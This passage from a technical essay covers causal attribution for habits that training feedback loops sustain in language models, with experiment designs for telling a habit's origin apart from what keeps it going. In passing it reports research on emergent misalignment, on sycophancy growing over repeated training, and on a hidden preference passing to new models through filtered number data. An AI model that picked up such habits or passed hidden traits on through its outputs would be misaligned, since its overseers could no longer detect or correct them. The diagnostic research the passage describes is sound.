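With the first reward in place, the expected final share of A is 51.1%. To delete that reward while freezing the second round, we keep the probabilities in the second column but use the final shares in the last column. This gives 52.3%, so the first reward seems to have made A slightly less common. If we regenerate the data instead, the probabilities also change and the expected share falls to 28.8%. On this calculation, the first reward raised the share of A by 22.3 points.

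The frozen-data answer is negative because the second update is larger for the learner that missed the first reward. That learner chooses A with probability 25%, so the update adds 1.5/0.25 = 6 to its log-odds, compared with 3 for the learner that received the reward and chooses A with probability 50%. On a log where the second choice is A, the learner that missed the first reward therefore overtakes the other. But freezing the data ignores the fact that such logs are half as common without the first reward.

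Rege states the theorem for a small change in the weight of the first reward. With the same numbers, the expected frozen-data effect is −0.017 per unit of weight and the correction is +0.242, so the full effect is +0.225.

In the body of the paper, Rege gives a different explanation of the reversal, in which a learner tries the worse option, earns nothing and so shifts towards the better one. This cannot happen under the paper's own update rule, which leaves the learner unchanged after an unrewarded choice. The proof avoids this error because it uses a rewarded choice of the better option, as above. However, it relies on drastic updates, since a single reward here moves the learner from 50% to 95%.

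### When logged data are enough

Developers can recover the full effect from logs if the learner influences its future data only through its recorded choices, which Rege calls the action-only case. The situations the learner faces and the rewards it receives can depend on what has happened so far, but not directly on the learner's parameters. Developers must also know the update rule and the probability that any version of the learner would give to each choice.

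The method is to reweight the logs. For each logged future, the developer multiplies together, over all later choices,

(probability of the choice for the changed learner) / (probability of the choice for the actual learner).

In the table, the changed learner chooses A half as often as the actual one and B 1.5 times as often, so logs with A get a weight of 0.5 and logs with B get a weight of 1.5. Applying these weights to the final shares in the last column gives 28.8%, the same result as regenerating the data. This method works only if the actual learner could have made every choice the changed one makes, because the logs contain no other choices.

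RL on mathematics problems checked by a program comes close to this case, because neither the problems nor the checker depends on the model's parameters. Conversations with users can also qualify, even if users adapt, as long as the log contains every answer they adapted to. The calculation fails if they also used the model in another product whose conversations nobody kept. It also fails if the model affects its rewards in some unknown way, which Rege shows with nearly the same construction as before, in which the logs are identical but the effects differ.

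The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the true probability of every log, but in practice there may be only one training run. The refitting model fits the action-only case, since its data are the model's own outputs and the sampling rule is known. But suppose the model writes 1,000 outputs in each generation. In the first generation after the push, about 624 of them show the behaviour, compared with an expected 376 without the push, and the weight for the actual dataset is less than 10⁻⁵⁴. A developer could in principle use the logs to work out what would have happened without the push, but would need an impossible number of them. Running the loop again without the push would be far easier.

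### How large the gap is with small updates

Rege also gives a reason to expect that the gap is often small. For the two-option learner, if the learning rate is low and neither option becomes too improbable, the gap between the full effect and the expected frozen-data effect is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the limit on the gap to a quarter.

The limit also depends on the length of training. With a constant learning rate η, it is

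L × R² × η² / (16c³),

where R is the number of rounds that remain, c is the lowest probability that either option reaches, and L is how steeply the measured behaviour responds to the learner's probabilities. If a developer divides the learning rate by ten and trains for ten times as many rounds, the limit stays the same. It also becomes very loose for entrenched habits. Lowering c from 10% to 1% makes it a thousand times as large.

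This can matter, as a small change to the refitting model shows. Each round now moves the model only a tenth of the way towards the share in its latest outputs, instead of the whole way. The table gives the effect of deleting the original push, which raised the share from 40% to 60%.

| Size of each update | Rounds after the push | Effect of deletion, data frozen | Effect of deletion, data regenerated |
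|---|---|---|---|
| All the way | 10 | 0 points | −95.5 points |
| A tenth of the way | 10 | −7.0 points | −25.3 points |
| A tenth of the way | 100 | practically 0 points | −95 points |

With smaller updates, the two answers are much closer together over the same ten rounds, but after a hundred rounds the gap is as large as it was with full updates. A low learning rate only delays the divergence here, because the low sampling temperature keeps pushing the share away from 50%.

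### Attribution within a single round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and making several updates on it. The batch is fixed within a round, so they use TracIn to score each record for its effect on that round's updates, and make no claim about later rounds. They warn that if scores ignore the model's influence on its data, the errors could "compound exponentially over rounds".

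The local scores are useful for finding faults. In a simple navigation game, the most harmful records often had badly estimated advantages. For example, the algorithm had marked a poor move as better than average. Hu and colleagues also followed a driving agent as it learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or an alternative had a negative one, whatever the traffic situation. Later, the influential records came mostly from situations similar to the one being examined. Once the agent had nearly finished learning, most scores were close to zero and mainly noise.

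A developer who first notices a habit at this last stage will find little in the current batch to explain it, because the records that built it belong to earlier rounds. The developer also can't tell from near-zero scores whether the habit persists by inertia or is maintained by many redundant records.

Local scores can mislead about the long term even when they are accurate for their own round. In a spacecraft-landing game, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026, *RL-IF*) found two records that helped to steady the lander but looked harmful over one round, though they were beneficial over several.

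Rege describes a compromise between local and full attribution, in which the changed model influences its new data for a limited number of rounds. After that, new data come from the model that ordinary training would have produced from the record so far. In the refitting model, a limit of one round recovers the whole 95.5 points, because the first regenerated dataset carries the entire difference forward. But the developer still has to follow that dataset's effects through all the later generations, because measuring after only one generation would give a difference of 24.8 points.

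### Evidence that the correction is small

Liu and colleagues tested how much the model's influence on its data matters in practice. Their estimator, RL-IF, follows the effect of removing a record through later updates (the "optimization effect") and through the data that later versions of the model collect (the "sampling effect"). They compared the full estimator with one without the sampling effect.

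The main test used two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and two consecutive rounds of PPO. The researchers picked 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each. They removed one subset at a time, retrained 32 times with newly collected data, and recorded the average change in a measure related to reward. They then scored how well each method predicted the ranking of these changes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

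| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Adding the sampling effect made practically no difference to the predictions. The retraining used new data, so this was a fair test of whether the effect improves predictions over this short period. Filtering out the records that the version without it scored as harmful also reduced the experience needed to match ordinary training, by an average of 42.8% across six tasks.

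We can still infer little about longer loops from this result, because with only two rounds, removing a record from the first can change just one later dataset. In the refitting model, regenerating one dataset widens the initial 20-point gap to only 24.8 points. A ranking score can also miss a change in size, since a sampling effect that doubled the influence of every subset would leave their order the same. Both versions of RL-IF left most of the variation in the rankings unexplained, so a moderate sampling effect could be hard to detect.

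Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the sampling effect can add over many rounds, relative to a bound on the optimization effect. It grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the proof assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the event. If the sampling effect can add at most 1% in the first round, the limit after 500 rounds is about 7%. If it can add up to 1% in every round, as it might with a constant learning rate, the same reasoning gives

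1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 144,

or 14,400%. The real effect could be far below this limit, but then the theorem is not the reason.

One of Liu and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the sampling effect can matter. On FrozenLake, a small navigation game, they removed single records and measured the effects. Including the sampling effect in the predictions raised their correlation with the measured effects from 0.461 to 0.687. The estimate is rough, because the lower figure has a standard error of 0.161, and TracIn scored 0.538. But the increase is consistent with Rege's theorem, since the learning rate on FrozenLake was 50 times as high as on the two robot tasks. Liu and colleagues accept that a small sampling effect "need not hold universally" and leave open when it becomes dominant.

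Successive model releases differ even more from these tests. What a simulated robot learns doesn't change the physics around it, but users and published text can change in response to a model. A developer may also train a new model on many of its predecessor's outputs, which is closer to refitting than to a small update. The evidence supports ignoring the sampling effect over a few rounds of cautious RL, but no comparable measurement exists for a habit that passes through several models.

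### Putting dates on a loop

A feedback loop between a model and its data, like runaway sexual selection, can be described as a chain of events over time in which nothing causes itself. The January model generates February's data, which train the March model, which generates April's data.

Rege's framework relies on the same fact. A learner updates only after it has observed an event, so changing how much it learns from the event can affect only later rounds. If users and a model seem to adapt to each other simultaneously, dividing time into shorter intervals usually reveals the order of the steps. For example, a user reads an answer before rating it, and the developer collects the rating before training on it.

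The developer can define a separate effect for each link in the chain by changing that link and regenerating everything after it. In the refitting example, deleting the push lowers the final share by 95.5 percentage points. Keeping the push but replacing the fifth generation's outputs with human text, in which 5% of examples show the behaviour, lowers it by 97.8 points. Replacing only the last generation's outputs with such text lowers it by 92.8 points.

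These effects add up to far more than the 97.8% of outputs that show the behaviour, because breaking the chain at any one of these points prevents most of the outcome. They therefore can't be read as shares of the credit. When examples are redundant, their individual effects add up to less than the total. In both cases, each number correctly measures the effect of one change made at a particular time. The loop is an ordinary sequence of causes in which the push raised the share in one model, that model generated the next dataset, and so on for ten generations.

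## Experiments that separate origin from persistence

A developer can test where a behaviour came from by withholding the suspected cause at the start of training, and can test why it persists by breaking the suspected feedback loop later. Neither test alone shows how the two causes combine. To find out, the developer can do four training runs, one for each combination of keeping or withholding the initial cause and keeping or breaking the loop.

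### The two-by-two design

In the invented example, the bonus for closing questions is the suspected origin of the behaviour, and later fine-tuning on the assistant's own answers is the suspected loop that sustains it. The developer trains one model with the bonus and one without it, then makes two copies of each. For each pair, the developer trains one copy on its own answers and the other on answers to the same prompts from a separate model trained without the bonus. All four copies then answer the same test prompts.

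The model without the bonus has to write its own later data, since answers saved from the original run could teach it the habit.

The table gives five idealised results, as shares of answers that end with a question.

| Bonus, loop intact | Bonus, loop cut | No bonus, loop intact | No bonus, loop cut | What the pattern shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% | The bonus produced the habit, which persists without the loop |
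| 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% | The bonus produced the habit, and the loop maintains it |
| 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% | The loop produces the habit even without the bonus |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 5% | Either the bonus or the loop is enough |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Something else, common to all four runs, produces the habit |

When the habit appears only with both the bonus and the loop, the bonus adds 75 percentage points if the loop is intact and none if it is cut. Those 75 points can't sensibly be divided between the two causes, because each has an effect only when the other is present.

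If a habit survives the cut, inertia may not be the reason, because a KL penalty or some other factor in both runs could be maintaining it. If the habit disappears, fine-tuning on the replacement answers may have trained it away, since few of them end with a question. The developer can check this by adding a run without this fine-tuning. If the habit survives in that run but not in the run with replacement answers, it can persist without the loop as long as nothing trains against it.

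### Making a clean cut

A model's habit may pass to later models through training data even after its visible signs are deleted from that data. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then had them continue number sequences. They kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They repeated this for ten generations in each of three lineages. When asked to choose an animal, the first models always named owls. Models named owls 55.6% of the time one generation later and still did so 21.1% of the time after ten, while the original model never named an owl in 300 answers.

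Every generation started from a fresh copy of the model, so the preference could not have persisted in the parameters and must have passed through the numbers. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because a high share of their outputs passed the filter, so the rate of decline may not be typical. They also used LoRA, which the effect may require. Still, the safest replacement data come from a model that never had the habit.

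Even clean replacement data can change a model in unintended ways. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) copied partly trained agents that played Atari games, froze one copy and used its play to train the other. The second copy started with the same parameters, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The researchers' explanation is that it overestimated the value of actions that were rare in the data and could not discover its mistakes because it never acted for itself. These agents choose actions by estimated value, so the result may not carry over to language models.

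Researchers disagree about a similar effect in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) concludes that RL resists forgetting mainly because it trains on the model's own recent outputs. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) finds that training on such outputs does not consistently reduce forgetting in distillation, where the learning rate matters much more. The four runs should therefore use the same learning rate and number of updates, and the developer should test unrelated abilities. If those also decline after the cut, general forgetting may explain why the habit was lost.

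### Random seeds and saved checkpoints

Each kind of experiment needs more than one run, because a small change in the setup can reverse the result. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits and then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly held steady or declined. In a rare exception, superstitious optimism grew when it was instilled with 24 examples, but declined when it was instilled with 26.

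Roe and colleagues took four cases in which a trait had grown and reran them with new random seeds. When they kept the same first model, optimism grew again in none of ten repeats and sycophancy in five of ten. When they retrained the first model too, none of the repeats reproduced the original increase. The developer should therefore vary the seed both before and after the point where the runs divide.

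Models with identical scores can also differ in ways that affect the next generation. Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-loving models that differed only in their random seeds. All eight named owls in every test answer, but the share of each model's number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

The number of runs needed depends on which effect the developer wants to estimate. Suppose the final share varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the developer trains four independent seeds of each kind of run. The standard error for the average effect of cutting the loop is then 10/√4 = 5 points. The interaction is the difference between the effect of the cut with the bonus and its effect without the bonus, and its standard error is 2 × 10/√4 = 10 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 16 seeds of each kind, or 64 runs in total.

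Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show when a behaviour appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested whether training on bad examples from a narrow area causes broad misalignment. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested became broadly misaligned consistently across seeds. The checkpoints showed that the misalignment appeared only after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task.

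Checkpoints can also help distinguish neutral copying from self-reinforcement, since both might leave the habit equally common at the end. If the share of responses with closing questions stays near 80% after the bonus ends, copying may be neutral. If it rises from 60% to 80% without a reward, something in the loop favours the habit.

### Four interventions on the present model

The developer can also experiment on the current model alone. The table gives the predictions for an assistant that now ends 80% of its answers with a question.

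| What sustains the habit | Stop training | Train on unrelated data | Replace the model's outputs with fresh data | Apply a brief opposing push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued reward, balanced by a penalty | Stays at 80% | Falls if the penalty remains | Stays near 80% while the reward continues | Returns to 80% |
| Inertia | Stays at 80% | Stays, or erodes slowly | Stays at 80% | Stays at the lower level |
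| Neutral copying | Stays at 80% | Stays in the same model, but a fresh model does not acquire it | Falls towards the rate in the fresh data | Stays near the lower level, with some drift |
| Self-reinforcement | Stops growing | Stops growing in the same model, and a fresh model does not acquire it | Falls towards the rate in the fresh data | Recovers from a small push but keeps falling after a large one |

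Stopping training does little to separate the explanations, because a model with fixed parameters keeps its learned behaviour. It mainly helps detect causes outside training. If the behaviour changes anyway, a change in the system prompt or in users' requests may be responsible.

Fresh data and a push against the habit can together distinguish all four explanations. Fresh data weaken the habit only if the model has been learning it from its own outputs. If they do weaken it, the push then distinguishes neutral copying from self-reinforcement. In the refitting model with a sampling temperature of 0.8, for example, the habit's share recovers after being pushed down to 60%, but keeps falling after being pushed down to 45%, which is below the tipping point. Under neutral copying, the expected share would stay where the push left it.

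The fresh data must be of the same kind as the outputs it replaces. Adding ordinary conversations to a month of arithmetic training would introduce a new pressure against ending replies with a question, so the habit would decline even if inertia had been preserving it.

Experiments by Roe and colleagues match parts of the table. With enough training examples, a mystical, effusive tone persisted for at least 20 rounds of supervised fine-tuning without growing, much as neutral copying predicts. Traits grew more reliably under repeated DPO, which used the latest model's answers as preferred examples and the original model's as rejected ones. This growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original model. Some loops therefore depend on inherited parameters as well as reused outputs, so replacing the data is not the only way to break them.

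Training against a behaviour can give misleading results if the new examples differ from the old ones in other ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models into misalignment and back out of it. The apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Answers without a closing question tend to be shorter, so a developer training against closing questions should match the lengths of the old and new examples.

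### The yoked experiment

Cutting a feedback loop usually changes the data too, so the effects of the two changes are hard to tell apart. Animal psychologists addressed a similar problem with the yoked design, which gives two animals the same outcomes but lets only one control them. In one experiment, one dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel. The other dog received the same number of shocks, for the same duration, but its panel did nothing. Most of the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape shocks.

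*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied this design to pairs of identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The copies played a text game that required two answers, each A or B, and they had already learned to answer B, then A. For one copy, that sequence earned a reward with 90% probability, and any other sequence with 10% probability. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Each copy also lost a fifth of the value of a reward whenever it answered B first.

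After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the parameters and trained both copies on a similar game with new answer symbols. Each copy learned four target sequences in separate runs. The copies with control gained an average of 4.02 points more than their yoked counterparts (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16; one point is 0.01 units of reward). They gained more in all eight pairs, although both groups eventually performed equally well. The advantage was 3.02 points across eight further starting models and 3.90 points in the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

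Schulz also trained reference copies that did no reward learning in the first game. The yoked copies learned the new game about as fast as the reference copies, while the copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. The difference between the yoked copies and those with control therefore came mostly from the benefit of having control, with little sign that lacking it did harm.

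However, the copies with control had also practised different answers from the yoked copies. They gave the usually rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for the yoked copies. Schulz then trained further copies to imitate the answers of the copies with control, without the rewards, and these imitators gained 3.35 points more than the references. Practice could therefore account for much of the benefit.

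A second experiment removed this difference. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same prewritten answers, with two rewards in every batch of eight. One copy's rewards always followed the sequence B, then A, while the other's were assigned to answers at random. The copies then learned a new task that required three answers in a row. Over the first eight updates, the probability of a fully correct sequence rose 8.67 percentage points more (7.71 to 9.45) in the copies whose rewards had followed the sequence, and it rose more in those copies in every pair.

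The second experiment kept the answers and the number of rewards the same, so it isolates the link between answer and reward. It does not show why the link matters, because rewards that follow a rule also push the parameters consistently in one direction. Schulz leaves open whether any training that pushes them consistently would help. The evidence comes from small models that played artificial games.

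Schulz measured how fast models later learned something new, not how long they kept a habit. The answer counts in the first experiment come closest to measuring persistence. Every copy began with the habit of answering B, then A, and the habit survived where rewards depended on it. The yoked copies more often answered A twice, which avoided the penalty. This fits the prediction for a reward that maintains a habit against an opposing pressure. To measure persistence directly, researchers could train the pairs from the second experiment on unrelated text and compare how quickly the old answer fades.

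### A proposal for the goblin habit

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for the Nerdy personality and suspects that fine-tuning on model outputs reinforced it. Four training runs from a checkpoint that predates the reward could test both claims.

| Run | Reinforcement learning | Later fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and reuse | With the Nerdy reward | The run's own new outputs |
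| Reward only | With the Nerdy reward | Outputs of a model that never had the reward |
| Reuse only | Without the Nerdy reward | The run's own new outputs |
| Neither | Without the Nerdy reward | Outputs of another model that never had the reward |

The runs without the Nerdy reward should still have the same number of RL updates on the same prompts, using the remaining rewards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar comparison of four runs that use identical data, steps, seeds and hardware and differ only in their rewards.

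For the main measurement, the developer would collect 10,000 answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts, without the Nerdy prompt or any instruction about goblins, and calculate the share that mention a creature unnecessarily. The developer would do this before training with the reward, after RL and after each round of fine-tuning, and repeat it with the Nerdy prompt to see how far the habit spreads.

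Suppose the final rate is 1% with both the Nerdy reward and reuse, 0.3% with the reward only, and 0.1% with reuse only or with neither. The reward would then be an origin cause, and reuse would account for 0.7 percentage points of the final rate. If reuse alone also produced 1%, the reward would not have been necessary, which would fit OpenAI's remark that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

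### Interacting causes and cost

Whether two causes interact can depend on how the developer measures their effects. Suppose the behaviour's rate is 0.1% with neither the reward nor reuse, 0.3% with either one alone and 0.9% with both. Reuse then adds 0.2 percentage points without the reward and 0.6 with it, so the causes interact if the developer measures effects as differences. They don't interact if the developer measures effects as ratios, because reuse triples the rate in both cases. The developer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

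Earlier training can also change how far a reward's effects spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small open models to mention goblins under particular system prompts. Some models then mentioned goblins under many other prompts, while others did so mainly under the ones used in training.

In one experiment, the habit was 61.9 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under other prompts on average. The gap was 51.3 points when the researchers first trained the model to respond to a playful prompt as it would with no system prompt. For sycophancy, the same prior training cut the gap from 26.0 to 5.6 points. A result from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for a model with a different training history.

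Sharing the early stages of training saves compute. If training takes nine units of compute before the runs split and one unit after, four separate runs take 40 units. Training two early models and splitting each into two runs takes 22. Doing this for four independent seeds would still take 88, so a company might start with a small model.

Researchers can use existing models to study habits that arise in pretraining. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, and releases about 7,000 checkpoints. The largest model has only 410 million parameters, and small models may understate some risks, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to broad misalignment.

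### When the original data or checkpoints are gone

If the developer has no checkpoint from before the bonus was added, they can't rerun the original training without the bonus. They can still test what maintains the habit, because those tests need only the current model. Training a new model with a similar bonus can show that such a bonus can produce the habit, but not that it did so in the original model.

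If the later data are missing, the developer may have to generate substitutes with the current model. These could contain more of the habit than the originals did, so the new runs would test the present loop rather than the historical one.

Old models also help detect a habit that no longer shows in a model's answers. Vo and colleagues tested their tenth-generation models without the usual system prompt, and none named an owl. Yet the models' internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with owl-loving models. When they added each tenth-generation model's difference to the original model's activity, the original named owls in 18.9% of answers under the same conditions. This test requires the original model but not the first owl-loving ones.

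### Why a successful repair does not reveal the origin

A repair shows that an intervention can change the habit now, but many interventions can do that without addressing what caused it. OpenAI's instruction to Codex suppressed talk of goblins, but the habit did not arise because that instruction was missing. In the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped the traits from growing, though the traits came from examples the researchers had chosen to instil them.

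*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar case, in which training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned and training on a small number of correct answers then suppressed the misalignment. Correct answers from a different subject also worked, so a developer who knew only that such a repair had worked could easily blame the wrong training data.

Even knowing where a model stores something helps little in deciding where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers that appeared to carry a fact with the layers where researchers could successfully change it. Once the analysis accounted for the layer edited, the fact's apparent location explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

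Removing a single factor can show that it maintains a behaviour if the behaviour then stops, but continues in a matched copy that keeps the factor. If the behaviour does not stop, the factor could still have caused it originally, because the behaviour may no longer depend on it.
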